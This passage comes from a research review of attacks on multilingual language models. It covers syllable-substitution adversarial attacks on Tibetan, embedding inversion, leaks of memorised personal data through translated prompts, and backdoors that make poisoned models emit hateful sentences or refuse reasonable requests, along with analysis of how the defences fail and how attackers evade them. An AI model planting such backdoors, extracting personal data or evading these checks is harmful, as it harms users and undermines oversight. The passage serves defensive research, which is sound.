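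## Altered inputs and leaked training data outside English

An attacker who plants a backdoor can sometimes reuse the same trigger in other languages. Adversarial examples are harder to reuse because the altered text has to mislead the model but not a human reader, and the changes that readers overlook depend on the writing system.

### What an attacker can change

Most attacks on English text add, delete or swap letters (for example, changing "excellent" to "excelent") or replace words with near-synonyms.

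Chinese has no letters to swap, but many of its characters sound the same. Most people type Chinese by entering a word's sound, so readers often see the wrong character and know what the writer meant. In 我在家 ("I am at home"), an attacker could replace 在 with 再, which is also pronounced zài but means "again". A reader would take 我再家 for a typing mistake, but the model receives a character with a different meaning. An attacker could also swap characters that look alike, such as 未 and 末, which differ only in which horizontal stroke is longer.

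*Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!* (Cao, Dawa and colleagues, 2023) describes three attacks designed for Chinese. WordHanding (2019) replaces words with others that sound the same. CWordAttacker (2020) rewrites words in traditional characters or in Pinyin, the standard Latin spelling of Chinese. PGAS (2022) replaces characters that have more than one pronunciation.

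Replacing words is harder in languages with rich inflection, where words change form to agree with each other. In the Spanish phrase "una película aburrida" ("a boring film"), an attacker who replaces "película" with "filme" must also change the other two words, giving "un filme aburrido". Many English attacks swap one word at a time, which would leave a grammatical error here. In Polish or Finnish, the noun's ending also depends on its role in the sentence. The attacker therefore needs software that can inflect words, which may not exist for a low-resource language.

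Tibetan letters combine into syllables, and a small mark called a tsheg separates one syllable from the next. A word has one or more syllables. For example, བོད་ཡིག (bod yig) means written Tibetan. Replacing the second syllable gives another ordinary word, བོད་སྐད (bod skad), which means spoken Tibetan. The two words have related meanings but are not synonyms.

### An attack on Tibetan syllables

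Cao and colleagues developed TSAttacker, an attack that replaces Tibetan syllables. They tested it on CINO, a model for Chinese, Tibetan, Mongolian, Uyghur and other languages of China. They fine-tuned a smaller and a larger version of CINO for three tasks: sorting news headlines into 12 subjects, sorting whole news articles into the same 12 subjects, and judging whether a text is positive or negative.

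The attacker doesn't need the model's parameters, but does need to see the probability it gives to each label. The attack has four steps:

1. For each syllable in the text, the attacker lists other syllables with similar embeddings, choosing from 7,652 common ones. The angle between the two embeddings can be at most 45 degrees.
2. He tries each candidate and keeps the one that most reduces the probability of the correct label.
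3. He hides each original syllable in turn to measure how much the model relies on it.
4. He ranks the replacements and makes them one after another until the label changes.

The ranking uses the score

H_i = softmax(S_i) · ΔP_i

Here S_i is the fall in the correct label's probability when the attacker hides syllable i, and ΔP_i is the fall when the attacker swaps it for the best replacement. The softmax function turns the S values into positive weights that add up to 1. The attacker therefore replaces a syllable early if the model relies on it and a damaging substitute is available.

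| Task | Average length in syllables | ASR, smaller model | ASR, larger model | Accuracy lost, smaller model | Accuracy lost, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 16 | 76.1% | 74.9% | 36.5 points | 34.3 points |
| News articles | 689 | 71.2% | 67.0% | 38.6 points | 32.8 points |
| Positive or negative | 28 | 63.8% | 65.7% | 22.4 points | 26.6 points |

The success rates are much higher than the losses in accuracy, probably because an attack counted as successful whenever the model's label changed, even if the original label was wrong. In the last task, which has only two labels, changing a wrong label makes it right. If 63.8% is a share of all test texts, the attack on the smaller model turned about 43% of them from right to wrong and about 21% from wrong to right. The loss in accuracy is therefore a better measure of the damage.

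Cao and colleagues judged the quality of the altered texts by the number of changed syllables, so it is also unclear how many still mean the same to a Tibetan reader. Words with opposite meanings often have similar embeddings because they occur in similar sentences. If the attack replaces a syllable meaning "good" with one meaning "bad", the model's label should change, and the text isn't an adversarial example in the strict sense.

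The study also shows why researchers need to know the script. The news dataset had spaces where Tibetan has a tsheg, the mark between syllables, and CINO's developers deleted the spaces when they used it. The smaller model's accuracy on news articles was 73.8% with spaces, 74.4% with nothing between the syllables, and 76.0% after Cao and colleagues restored the tsheg. A researcher who didn't notice the problem would be attacking a model already weakened by badly formed text.

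### Comparing several languages

*Are Multilingual BERT models robust?* (2021), an early study of attacks on multilingual models, tested mBERT on question answering in seven languages, including Arabic and Hindi. The attacker added a misleading statement to the passage that contained the answer, which is a larger change than altering a few characters. The attack reduced performance by as much as 85% and worked best when the statement was in the same language as the question. It had a stronger effect on mBERT than on BERT, the monolingual version.

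*Code-Mixing on Sesame Street* (2021) instead mixed words from other languages into English sentences, as many bilingual people do. One of its two attacks, POLYGLOSS, depends on dictionaries, and the researchers had to leave Swahili and Urdu out of one test because they couldn't find suitable ones. A shortage of language tools can therefore hinder both attackers and anyone who wants to test a model before attackers do.

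*Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) includes a test of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on XNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers replaced words with substitutes suggested by a BERT model. The attack affected every language tested, but Gemini's answers were much more stable in English than in the others. The researchers attribute this to Gemini's stronger grasp of English, the main language of its training data.

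The attack may explain part of the difference. BERT suggests words that fit the context but aren't necessarily synonyms. Replacing "open" with "closed" can change whether one sentence follows from another, so the original answer may no longer be correct. If BERT's suggestions were worse in other languages, Gemini would look less robust there even if it handled every language equally well.

### A fifteen-language dataset with no results by language

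Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also used XNLI, but they didn't test altered inputs. In *An Inversion Attack Against Obfuscated Embedding Matrix in Language Model Inference*, which is included in the survey by Lent and colleagues, they attacked a method for hiding a customer's text from the company that runs the model.

A model stores an embedding for every piece of text in its vocabulary. Under this method, the customer replaces each piece with a code and disguises its embedding, so that the company can run the model without reading the text. The disguise, called a glide-reflection, looks complicated, but in the published version it simplifies to

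e′_k = e_k − 2ē + b

Here e_k is the k-th number in the original embedding, ē is the average of all its numbers, and b is a secret random number. The disguise therefore shifts every number by the same amount. If the original is (3, 5, 4) and b is 0.5, the result is (−4.5, −2.5, −3.5). The second number is still 2 more than the first and 1 more than the third.

An attacker inside the company calculates these differences for every disguised embedding and compares them with those in the public version of the model. The closest match reveals the hidden piece of text. Lin and colleagues recovered 100% of the pieces, even after ten rounds of disguise and further training. Using different random numbers for each position would hide the differences, but doing so reduced the model's accuracy to nearly 50%.

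The success rate was the same for mBERT on XNLI as for two models tested on English data. Lin and colleagues give no results for individual languages, but there is little reason to expect differences, because the attack matches vocabulary entries and works the same way on a piece of a Thai word as on a piece of an English one. It breaks this method in any language the model covers, but the result is not evidence about the security of Thai or Swahili in particular.

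### Does a model memorise more of a small language?

A model may also leak the text it was trained on. Memorisation is called discoverable if the model, given the beginning of a training text, continues it with the original words. It is called extractable if an attacker who doesn't have the training data can get the model to reproduce it. Most of the multilingual evidence is about discoverable memorisation, which shows what a model could leak but not how easily an outsider could obtain it.

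A model could memorise either more or less of a language that has little training text. Developers often oversample these languages, so the model may see each English page once and each Swahili page ten times, and repetition is one of the main causes of memorisation. But a model that has seen little Swahili may not have learned the language well, which makes it harder to reproduce a passage token for token.

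The largest study, *Shared Path* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), finds only a weak overall relationship. It tested 95 languages on two families of models with public training data, mGPT and mT5, and asked the models to complete up to 50,000 passages per language. Even the model that memorised most, the 13-billion-parameter mGPT, reproduced the next 15 tokens exactly in only 1.56% of cases.

Luo and colleagues argue that an ordinary correlation hides the pattern because it ignores how languages help each other. A model that has seen a lot of Turkish, for instance, may need less Azerbaijani text to learn Azerbaijani. They therefore linked languages that the model represents similarly and calculated

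ρ = Σ (m_i − m_j)(t_i − t_j) / √[ Σ (m_i − m_j)² · Σ (t_i − t_j)² ]

Here m is the amount of memorisation in a language, t is its amount of training text, and each sum covers all linked pairs i and j. The result is negative if the language with less text in a pair tends to have more memorisation. It ranges from −1 to 1, like an ordinary correlation.

They measured memorisation by exact reproduction and by the probability the model assigns to the right continuation. The table shows how each measure correlates with the amount of training text.

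| Model | Exact, all languages | Probability, all languages | Exact, linked languages | Probability, linked languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT-101 | −0.13 | −0.36 | −0.24 | −0.56 |
| mGPT-1.3B | 0.22 | −0.39 | −0.49 | −0.63 |
| mGPT-13B | 0.18 | −0.39 | −0.13 | −0.78 |
| mT5-small | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.53 |
| mT5-base | −0.12 | 0.48 | −0.15 | 0.03 |
| mT5-large | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

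In all three mGPT models, the language with less text in a linked pair tended to show more memorisation. The mT5 results don't follow this pattern consistently. Luo and colleagues suggest this may be because mT5 learns by filling in gaps rather than by continuing a text.

The strongest correlations come from the probability measure, which is the less direct evidence of memorisation. A model can assign a high probability to a continuation it has never seen if the text is predictable, as web text in small languages may be. The researchers also chose a separate threshold for linking languages in each model, although they report that the trends hold over a range of thresholds.

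Differences in memorisation between languages appear to be systematic. Languages with high memorisation at one prompt length also had high memorisation at others, with correlations above 0.9 in the mGPT models. The ranking was also similar across model sizes. These differences could reflect the languages themselves or the text collected for each of them.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Satvaty, Visman and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization is Language-Sensitive*, found that the direction depends on the stage of training. They compared English with Dutch, Slovenian, Polish and Czech, using four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. The training data was mostly English, and the other four languages together made up less than 1% of it. These languages are low-resource only in Pythia's training data.

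The study used parallel texts so that the content was the same in every language. It also adjusted prompt lengths. Pythia's vocabulary suits English, so a passage of 32 English tokens takes about 53 tokens in Dutch and 74 in Polish. With 32 tokens in every language, the model would have seen less of the passage in Polish than in English.

The models memorised more of the European Parliament proceedings, which were in the pre-training data, in the four smaller languages than in English. The reverse was true of medical documents, which the researchers introduced during fine-tuning. Both results fit the competing explanations. The proceedings may have been a large share of the Slovenian in Pythia's training data, so it had little else to learn the language from. The model was already good at English before fine-tuning and could pick up new English passages more easily.

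Satvaty and colleagues also measured the risk of membership inference (detecting whether a text was in the training data). Their method uses perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) )

N is the number of tokens, and P is the probability the model gives to each token, given the tokens before it. Training on a text usually lowers its perplexity. The attacker divides the text's perplexity before training by its perplexity afterwards and treats a high ratio as a sign that the text was in the training data.

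Ratios were higher in the smaller languages, and the researchers conclude that these languages are more vulnerable, but higher ratios don't necessarily show this. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the perplexity of a Slovenian training text from 400 to 20, a ratio of 20. If the model has also become better at Slovenian overall, the perplexity of an unseen Slovenian text might fall from 400 to 25, a ratio of 16. An attacker would then struggle to tell the two texts apart, even though both ratios are high. Vulnerability depends on the gap between seen and unseen texts in the same language, but the test, as the study describes it, calculates the ratio only for training texts.

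The amount of text may not be the main factor in leakage. In *The Model's Language Matters*, Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2026) trained models on medical texts in English, Spanish, French and Italian, then tested them for extraction, membership inference and counterfactual memorisation, which compares how well a model handles a text when it was in the training data and when it wasn't. They report that leakage follows structural properties of the language and was strongest in Italian. But they compared six linguistic properties across only four languages, so at least one property could easily match the order of the results by chance.

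### Leaks through translated prompts

The studies by Luo, Satvaty and Mishra used prompts in the same language as the training text. If a model stores information in a form shared across languages, an attacker might recover English training text by prompting in French.

*OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models recall books across languages, using 31,500 excerpts from 20 English books in ten languages. These included new translations into Sesotho, Yoruba, Maithili, Malagasy, Setswana and Tahitian, which no model could have seen in training. The models still recalled content across languages, and GPT-4o named the title and author of 69% of the excerpts in the new translations. However, recognising a famous book is easier than reproducing a private detail, because thousands of summaries and reviews mention the book's characters and plot.

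Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, looked for leaked personal details. They took English web passages that came just before 9,005 Twitter handles, 4,695 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers, and translated the passages into French, Italian, Spanish and German. Each prompt was 200 tokens long, and a leak counted only if the model produced the exact detail.

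They tested seven models. Three, including GPT-J, were trained mainly on English, and their training data is known to include the collection the passages came from. The other four, from the Llama and Qwen families, are multilingual, and their developers haven't said whether they trained on it. The table shows the number of leaks for one model of each kind.

| Model | Detail | English | French | Italian | Spanish | German |
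|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Handles | 1,020 | 426 | 450 | 444 | 337 |
| GPT-J 6B | Emails | 726 | 121 | 114 | 108 | 109 |
| GPT-J 6B | Phone numbers | 495 | 18 | 16 | 21 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Handles | 548 | 492 | 501 | 488 | 389 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Emails | 329 | 195 | 192 | 187 | 183 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Phone numbers | 388 | 111 | 103 | 111 | 55 |

GPT-J leaked more than Llama in English but less in the other four languages, where the difference was small for handles and much larger for email addresses and phone numbers. GPT-J is the larger model, so size doesn't explain why it leaked less in those languages. Nazare and colleagues conclude that multilingual training makes it easier for memorised details to cross between languages.

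The phone numbers are the strongest evidence of memorisation, because a model can't guess them from a person's name. It can sometimes guess a handle or an email address that way, and names usually stay the same in translation. Llama's 111 leaks of phone numbers in French are therefore hard to explain without memorisation, but they are only 29% of the English total, compared with 90% for handles. Handles have the highest raw count of leaks, but not the highest rate, contrary to what Nazare and colleagues write. In English, Llama leaked 12.9% of the phone numbers and only 6.1% of the handles.

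To check that the models hadn't seen the translations, the researchers searched the web for 200 translated passages of each type. They found no matches, so the passages themselves were probably not in the training data. But a handle or email address could still have appeared on some other French page, in which case the leak wouldn't have crossed from English.

Nazare and colleagues also compared the models' internal vectors for the English prompts and their translations. The vectors were most similar in the middle layers, which is consistent with a shared representation. They add that the models with the most similar vectors also leaked most completely across languages, but their figures for handles don't support this. Qwen2.5 7B had much more similar vectors than Llama 3.2 3B, yet it leaked only 74–81% as many handles in French, Italian and Spanish as in English, compared with 89–91% for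 Llama.

Exact wording mattered more than language. When the researchers paraphrased the English prompts, leaks of handles and email addresses fell to between a quarter and a third of the original number, and with paraphrases in the other languages they fell to about a tenth. An attacker would therefore need a close translation of the passage that came before the personal detail. Anyone who has that passage can probably find the original page with a search engine, unless that page has gone offline.

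## Whether defences built for English work in other languages

Developers can defend a model by filtering poisoned examples out of the training data, correcting a model that already has a backdoor, or disguising embeddings before anyone steals them. The defence papers in the survey by Lent and colleagues tested only English, so most of the evidence on other languages comes from studies that propose an attack and then run existing defences against it. These researchers have little reason to tune the defences, so their results may understate how well carefully tuned defences could work.

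### Filtering the training data

Developers of translation systems collect sentence pairs from the web and discard those that look wrong. Jun Wang and colleagues tried two common filters on the poisoned Malay–Javanese pairs they had used to corrupt Indonesian–English translation.

One was language identification. The researchers used fastText, a small classifier that recognises 176 languages, to score how well both sides of each pair matched their language labels. The other filter, LASER, checks whether two sentences mean the same. It turns sentences in different languages into embeddings and compares them with a score called CSLS, which usually has this form:

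CSLS(x, y) = 2 cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

Here x and y are the embeddings of the two sentences, and r(x) is the average cosine similarity between x and its nearest neighbours in the other language. Subtracting r(x) and r(y) keeps generic sentences, which resemble many others, from getting high scores.

Each filter removed the 20% of pairs with the lowest scores. The table shows how much of the poison was left.

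| Kind of poison | After language identification | After LASER |
|---|---|---|
| Words inserted | 76.07% | 90.71% |
| Translation replaced | 99.85% | 97.09% |
| Misfiled sentences | 50.71% | 99.99% |

Deleting a fifth of the pairs at random would have left about 80% of the poison, so four of the six results are worse than chance. Language identification caught only about one in 700 of the pairs with a replaced translation, and a developer would have to discard about 86,000 of the 430,000 Malay–Javanese pairs to achieve that.

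The replaced translations passed so easily because Jun Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo write the sentences, which were simple and clean, whereas the genuine Malay–Javanese pairs contained a lot of noise. The misfiled Indonesian–English sentences passed LASER because it compares meaning and ignores the language label. Language identification caught half of them, so a developer would do better to run both filters, but neither stops replaced translations.

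Inserting stray words into a sentence pair sometimes raised its LASER score in the low-resource language pair, even though it should make the translation worse and lower the score. Jun Wang and colleagues don't test why. One possible reason is that the attacker inserts related words on both sides, such as the words for two drinks or two numbers. Some of the original sentence pairs are scraps of software menus that barely match, so the inserted words may be the closest match in the pair, especially if LASER represents Javanese poorly. The insertion may also make each sentence less like its neighbours, which lowers r(x) and r(y) and therefore raises the score.

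This rarely happened in Indonesian–English, even after the researchers cut that dataset to the same size and inserted the same errors. Clean pairs there probably match well, so a stray word worsens the match more. But better data doesn't guarantee a reliable filter. Jun Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which carefully designed poison got past Bicleaner, a tool for cleaning translation data, in English and German.

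Even removing half of the poison might achieve little, because success in Indonesian–English hardly changed with the amount.

Checking the finished model's translations by hand may not help either. Native speakers rated 50 translations from a clean model and a poisoned one on a ten-point scale. Average accuracy was 7.7 for the clean model and 7.6 for the poisoned one in English–Malay, and 7.4 and 7.1 in English–Indonesian.

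### Correcting a model that has a backdoor

He and colleagues ran four defences on the version of BLOOM that they had poisoned in Spanish and Indonesian:

- ONION deletes suspicious words from the input. It measures how much a text's perplexity falls when each word is left out, and deletes the words that cause a large fall. He and colleagues used mGPT to calculate the perplexity.
- Clean fine-tuning trains the model further on harmless examples, in this case 500 in each of the twelve languages.
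- BEEAR searches for a change to the model's internal vectors that brings out bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite that change.
- CleanGen compares the model with a trusted reference model as it writes. For each token, it divides the probability from the suspect model by the probability from the reference model. If the ratio reaches a threshold, here 20, it uses the reference model's choice instead.

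These are the success rates, in percent, for the attack that makes BLOOM refuse reasonable requests in English:

| Language | No defence | ONION | Clean fine-tuning | BEEAR | CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (poisoned) | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 90.3 | 0.5 |
| Indonesian (poisoned) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 91.3 | 0.2 |
| English | 99.8 | 75.8 | 93.5 | 84.3 | 10.3 |
| French | 99.2 | 47.5 | 97.5 | 85.8 | 0.0 |
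| Portuguese | 99.8 | 99.2 | 98.2 | 80.3 | 0.3 |
| Vietnamese | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.2 | 78.2 | 0.2 |
| Chinese | 99.8 | not reported | 98.3 | 81.5 | 0.0 |
| Russian | 82.3 | 64.0 | 75.7 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| German | 60.2 | 59.7 | 48.2 | 42.0 | 0.0 |
| Japanese | 34.3 | 18.8 | 20.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Thai | 14.2 | 16.5 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Korean | 7.8 | 12.0 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The published averages make ONION look slightly more effective than it was, because the average without a defence covers twelve languages and the average with ONION covers only eleven. The missing language is Chinese, in which the attack worked very well. The next table uses the same eleven languages for every average.

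| Attacker's aim | No defence | ONION | Clean fine-tuning | BEEAR | CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful sentence | 58.8 | 51.9 | 53.4 | 51.3 | 0.0 |
| Refusal in English | 72.4 | 63.0 | 68.9 | 50.4 | 1.1 |
| Refusal in the user's language | 53.9 | 46.9 | 51.5 | 49.1 | 2.5 |
| Company name | 55.0 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 50.1 | 0.0 |

BEEAR almost eliminated English refusals in Russian, Japanese, Thai and Korean, four languages missing from BLOOM's pre-training data, but left at least 78% in every language BLOOM was pre-trained on. Perhaps a backdoor that has only partly transferred is easier to remove, although German doesn't fit that explanation.

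ONION is the clearest test of whether an English defence carries over, and it did not consistently work better in English than in other languages. It reduced English refusals more in French than in English. For the company name, attack success fell from 99.8% to 36.0% in English and 45.2% in French, but only to 82.5% in Portuguese and 86.8% in Vietnamese. The type of trigger also matters, because ONION is best suited to odd strings such as "cf", and He and colleagues used an ordinary, fluent remark. Much of its failure would probably have occurred in an English-only study too.

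With GPT-4o, ONION helped in a different set of languages. With poisoned French data, refusals fell from 99.0% to 83.0% in English, from 95.3% to 44.7% in Japanese and from 100% to 58.0% in Thai. In the other eight languages tested, they fell by less than one percentage point. With poisoned Chinese data, refusals fell from 97.7% to 58.0% in English, from 100% to 71.7% in French, from 97.3% to 47.7% in Japanese and from 99.3% to 57.0% in Thai. They did not fall by more than four percentage points in any other language.

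The way ONION splits text into words could explain the Japanese and Thai results. Neither language puts spaces between words, and in the published Japanese examples a space comes just before the trigger. If ONION splits text at spaces, it would treat the whole trigger as one word and could delete it in a single step, whereas in German it would have to pick out four everyday words one by one. If this is the reason, ONION succeeded in Japanese only because of the space, and an attacker could prevent that by leaving it out.

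#### The trusted reference model

CleanGen worked in every language, but it needs a reference model without the backdoor. He and colleagues trained one on clean data in all twelve languages. They argue that a developer who already had such a model would have little reason to train another on data of doubtful origin.

The researchers also tested CleanGen with a reference model that had a different backdoor, which made it refuse requests. CleanGen still suppressed the hateful sentence completely, but the combined system refused requests in 60.8% of tests. The rate was 55.3% when the reference model's trigger was a topic that the suspect model had never learned to react to. CleanGen treated the suspect model's normal words as suspicious because the reference model assigned them low probability, and replaced them with a refusal.

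It is unclear how much these defences harm normal use. He et al. checked accuracy on four multilingual benchmarks, but they compared clean and poisoned models with no defence in place. ONION may delete harmless words from ordinary requests, and CleanGen has to run two models.

### Disguising embeddings

The simplest protection for a stored embedding is random noise:

e′ = (e + λε) / ‖e + λε‖

Here e is the original embedding, ε is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, and λ sets the strength of the noise. Dividing by the length keeps every embedding the same length. The noise should obscure exact wording before general meaning, so users can still search but an attacker can't reconstruct the text.

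Chen, Lent and Bjerva tested this defence against vec2text and concluded that it protects monolingual embeddings well but multilingual ones less well. This is their main evidence that defences designed for English may fail in other languages. A fair comparison has to consider both leakage and usefulness, because the same λ may distort one model's embeddings more than another's.

Chen, Xu and Bjerva later measured both for ALGEN, the attack that needs few leaked texts. They measured usefulness as accuracy on an English task in which a classifier chooses one of three labels for how two sentences are related. The weakest noise they tried, λ = 0.001, changed the reconstructions very little and serves as a baseline.

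| Victim model | Rouge-L, λ = 0.001 | Rouge-L, λ = 0.05 | Accuracy, λ = 0.001 | Accuracy, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 43.3 | 22.8 | 66.5% | 59.0% |
| GTR (monolingual) | 36.5 | 22.3 | 60.0% | 46.5% |
| mT5 (multilingual) | 38.0 | 21.6 | 61.5% | 54.0% |
| mBERT (multilingual) | 35.8 | 22.3 | 51.5% | 50.5% |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | 37.9 | 20.6 | 74.5% | 49.5% |

Noise protected the two multilingual models about as well as the others, with no greater drawbacks. This suggests that noise isn't inherently weaker on multilingual models, but it doesn't refute the earlier finding, since the attack was different and all the text was English. With only 200 test examples, differences of a few points in accuracy also mean little.

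Noise has little effect on the attack until there is enough of it to harm the classifier too. At λ = 0.01, Rouge-L was still between 34 and 40. An ada-002 embedding has 1,536 numbers and a length of 1, so noise at that setting has a typical length of 0.01 × √1536, or about 0.4. At λ = 0.05, the noise is about twice as long as the embedding, which explains why both the attack and the classifier did so much worse.

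#### Could an attacker get round the mask?

Chen, Lent and Bjerva propose a mask that hides part of each embedding. It needs no further training, and they report that it works for both monolingual and multilingual models.

A mask should make an inversion model trained on unmasked embeddings less accurate. But an attacker who can query the service can get masked embeddings of his own texts and train a new inversion model on them, perhaps without knowing that the mask exists. If the mask always hides the same few numbers, he loses only the information in those numbers. Most of the information has to stay in the embedding for the service to remain useful.

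Chen, Xu and Bjerva didn't test the mask, but they did test two other fixed disguises. One shuffles the numbers in each embedding into a new order. The other, WET, was designed as a watermark and multiplies each embedding by a secret matrix T. ALGEN can undo T while it learns its own conversion matrix W from leaked texts:

(eT)(T⁻¹W) = eW

The attacker doesn't need to find T, because the calculation gives T⁻¹W directly. In attacks on ada-002, shuffling lowered Rouge-L from 38.2 to 33.9, and WET lowered it to 31.7. WET also cut the classifier's accuracy from 74.5% to 64.5%. A fixed mask would probably be just as weak against an attacker who holds leaked texts and their masked embeddings.

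#### Differential privacy and learned protection

Differential privacy adds noise to mathematically limit how confidently anyone can tell similar inputs apart. Chen, Xu and Bjerva tested two versions. With this protection, the attack's Rouge-L score was between 10.9 and 13.4, and their control, random embeddings, scored 12.4, so the attack had apparently recovered nothing. They still counted both versions as failures because the attack kept more than 25% of its original score.

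They also report that the classifier remained almost as accurate as before at the weakest privacy setting. This suggests that the embeddings still contained information about meaning, some of which an attack designed for this kind of noise might recover. Differential privacy still looks like the most promising defence they tried, but they tested it only on English text.

*Eguard* (2024) trains an additional network to transform embeddings so that they reveal less about the original text. It reports that this reduced successful inversion from above 95% to 4%. For T5, processing times rose from 6–15 milliseconds to 21–34 milliseconds. The network learns this protection from examples, so a service would need to check it in each language its customers use.

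### What a defence needs from each language

Defences that use noise, shuffling or masks operate on the numbers in an embedding, so they can be applied to text in any language. Most defences against backdoors need tools or data for the specific language. Language identification needs a classifier that can tell Javanese from neighbouring languages, ONION needs a language model that can recognise normal Javanese, and clean fine-tuning needs trustworthy Javanese examples. Jun Wang and colleagues make the same point about two published defences for machine translation, which use language models to find suspicious training pairs or inputs.

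An invented example shows how a weak language model undermines ONION. In an English sentence, removing a stray "cf" lowers the perplexity from 300 to 60, while removing any other word changes it by less than 20, so ONION can easily identify "cf" as the inserted word. In a language that the model handles poorly, removing the inserted word might lower the perplexity only from 900 to 800, while removing an ordinary word might lower it by 150, so ONION would delete the ordinary word instead.

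Tokenisers, the programs that split text into pieces for a model, add to the problem. Chen, Biswas and colleagues note that a disproportionate share of the pieces in multilingual models' vocabularies is in the Latin script. Words in other scripts may therefore break into many short fragments, which makes it harder for a defence to assess or remove a whole word.

Developers could try to work around the shortage of tools by translating every input into English before the model reads it. That should disable a backdoor whose trigger is the German language or a sequence of languages, because the model would see only English. It wouldn't stop the attack by He and colleagues, whose trigger still works after translation. It would also make users depend on machine translation, which tends to be worst in the languages with the fewest tools and which attackers can poison too.

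The researchers behind three of the main attacks say they have no adequate defence. He et al. write that no existing approach effectively counters their attack, and Chen, Xu and Bjerva say the same of ALGEN. The only defence Jun Wang et al. propose for multilingual translation is more careful checking of web data, and they call for new tools designed for low-resource languages.

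## Whether English-only testing understates the risk

The case for testing in more languages usually rests on four premises:

1. Deployed models serve people in many languages.
2. Attacks succeed more often in some languages than in others.
3. A weakness in one language can harm people who use another.
4. Defences that work in English may fail elsewhere.

Lent and colleagues argue along these lines, as do several of the studies they cite. These premises don't quite support the usual conclusion that English-only testing understates the risk, because the second would still be true if attacks succeeded more often in English than in any other language.

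### One model, many users

Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 20 datasets for their coverage of Hausa, Swahili and French. They write that developers routinely cite safety tests in a dozen or more languages as evidence that a model is safe for people who don't use English. That evidence may be weak, because a dataset with 20,000 examples in 14 languages may contain only a few hundred for one of those languages, all machine translations that a single person checked.

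Attackers can poison Javanese training data even if hardly anyone talks to the model in Javanese. Whether that endangers people who use other languages depends on the third premise. If it doesn't endanger them, a sceptic could argue that the weakness affects only a small share of users, because most people use a few large languages.

### Whether scores compare across languages

Published success rates differ widely between languages, but they show a difference in vulnerability only if the researchers measured every language the same way. The twenty-language inversion study by Chen and colleagues shows how hard consistent measurement is.

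All the texts were 32 tokens long, but 32 tokens hold more text in some languages than in others. The Japanese texts averaged 2.9 counted words and the German ones 17.3, so a single wrong character can spoil about a third of the words in a Japanese text but only about 6% in a German one. The low Japanese count also lowers BLEU scores, because a three-word text has no run of four words to match. The Chinese count of 5.8 is also doubtful, since six Chinese words usually come to about ten characters, far fewer than 32 tokens normally hold.

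The choice of score changes the ranking. These are the final results for six of the languages:

| Language | BLEU | Token F1 | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 31.4 | 61.9 | 64.6 |
| Turkish | 24.5 | 50.4 | 57.5 |
| Arabic | 22.9 | 48.2 | 94.2 |
| Hebrew | 18.8 | 45.1 | 93.0 |
| Chinese | 17.5 | 29.2 | 83.4 |
| Japanese | 8.6 | 9.6 | 81.7 |

German is the easiest of the six languages to recover when measured by BLEU, but the second hardest, after Turkish, when measured by ROUGE. Every language in a non-Latin script except Punjabi, where the corrector failed, has a higher ROUGE score than both German and Turkish. The scores divide so neatly by script that the difference probably comes from the scoring program.

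The amount of training text also differed, at 600,000 or a million texts per language. The texts were random samples from the web, so their subjects may also differ between languages, and subject strongly affects how often an attack succeeds. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* kept all texts to the same length, and its attack exactly recovered health-related instructions almost twice as often as general ones.

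Results for English show the same problem. In the earlier inversion studies from Aalborg, an attack on ME5 embeddings of English text scored 80.9 BLEU with one collection of texts and 48.5 with another. That 32-point difference is as large as the one between English and Spanish in the four-language study.

Scores also fall when a reconstruction comes out in the wrong language. *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* reports less of this confusion in low-resource languages, so the penalty may also vary by language.

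Above all, the twenty-language study has no English baseline. English isn't among the 20 languages listed in its supplement, and the only English result Chen and colleagues mention comes from earlier work and compares two victim models. Their study can suggest that Kazakh text is easier to recover than Hebrew text, but it can't show that English tests understate the risk to either.

Other inversion studies do include English, but they disagree. English was the hardest language to recover in the four-language study but not with ALGEN.

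Attack success can clearly differ by language, at least for one model and attack, even though scores are hard to compare across languages. The best evidence comes from backdoor experiments by He and colleagues, which used equal amounts of data in all twelve languages. For one attack, they only had to look for a fixed English sentence, so neither word-splitting nor translation could affect the score. Success still ranged from 0% in German to 92% in Chinese among the unpoisoned languages.

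### Harm that crosses languages

Lent and colleagues support the third premise with an argument from earlier work on jailbreaking. A model's poor performance in a small language used to harm mainly the people who speak it. Now attackers can exploit that weakness to harm everyone, so a model's security is "only as strong as its weakest link".

Some backdoors spread to nearly every other language and some to almost none, so a weakness in one language can harm users of another but doesn't always.

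The attack by He and colleagues was clearly less effective against Llama 3 than against Gemma. Li and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the attack as equally effective against Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma.

The models that He and colleagues tested are also old and mostly small. None is more recent than 2024, and the largest open model has 8 billion parameters.

Recent papers don't always test recent models. Nazare and colleagues' 2026 work on leaked personal details tested GPT-Neo, GPT-J, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, also from 2026, uses models with up to 24 billion parameters, chosen because their triggers work reliably. It is useful evidence that backdoors planted in pre-training can work in larger models. But those triggers only make a model switch languages, so the results don't show whether harmful behaviour learned in one language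 spreads to another.

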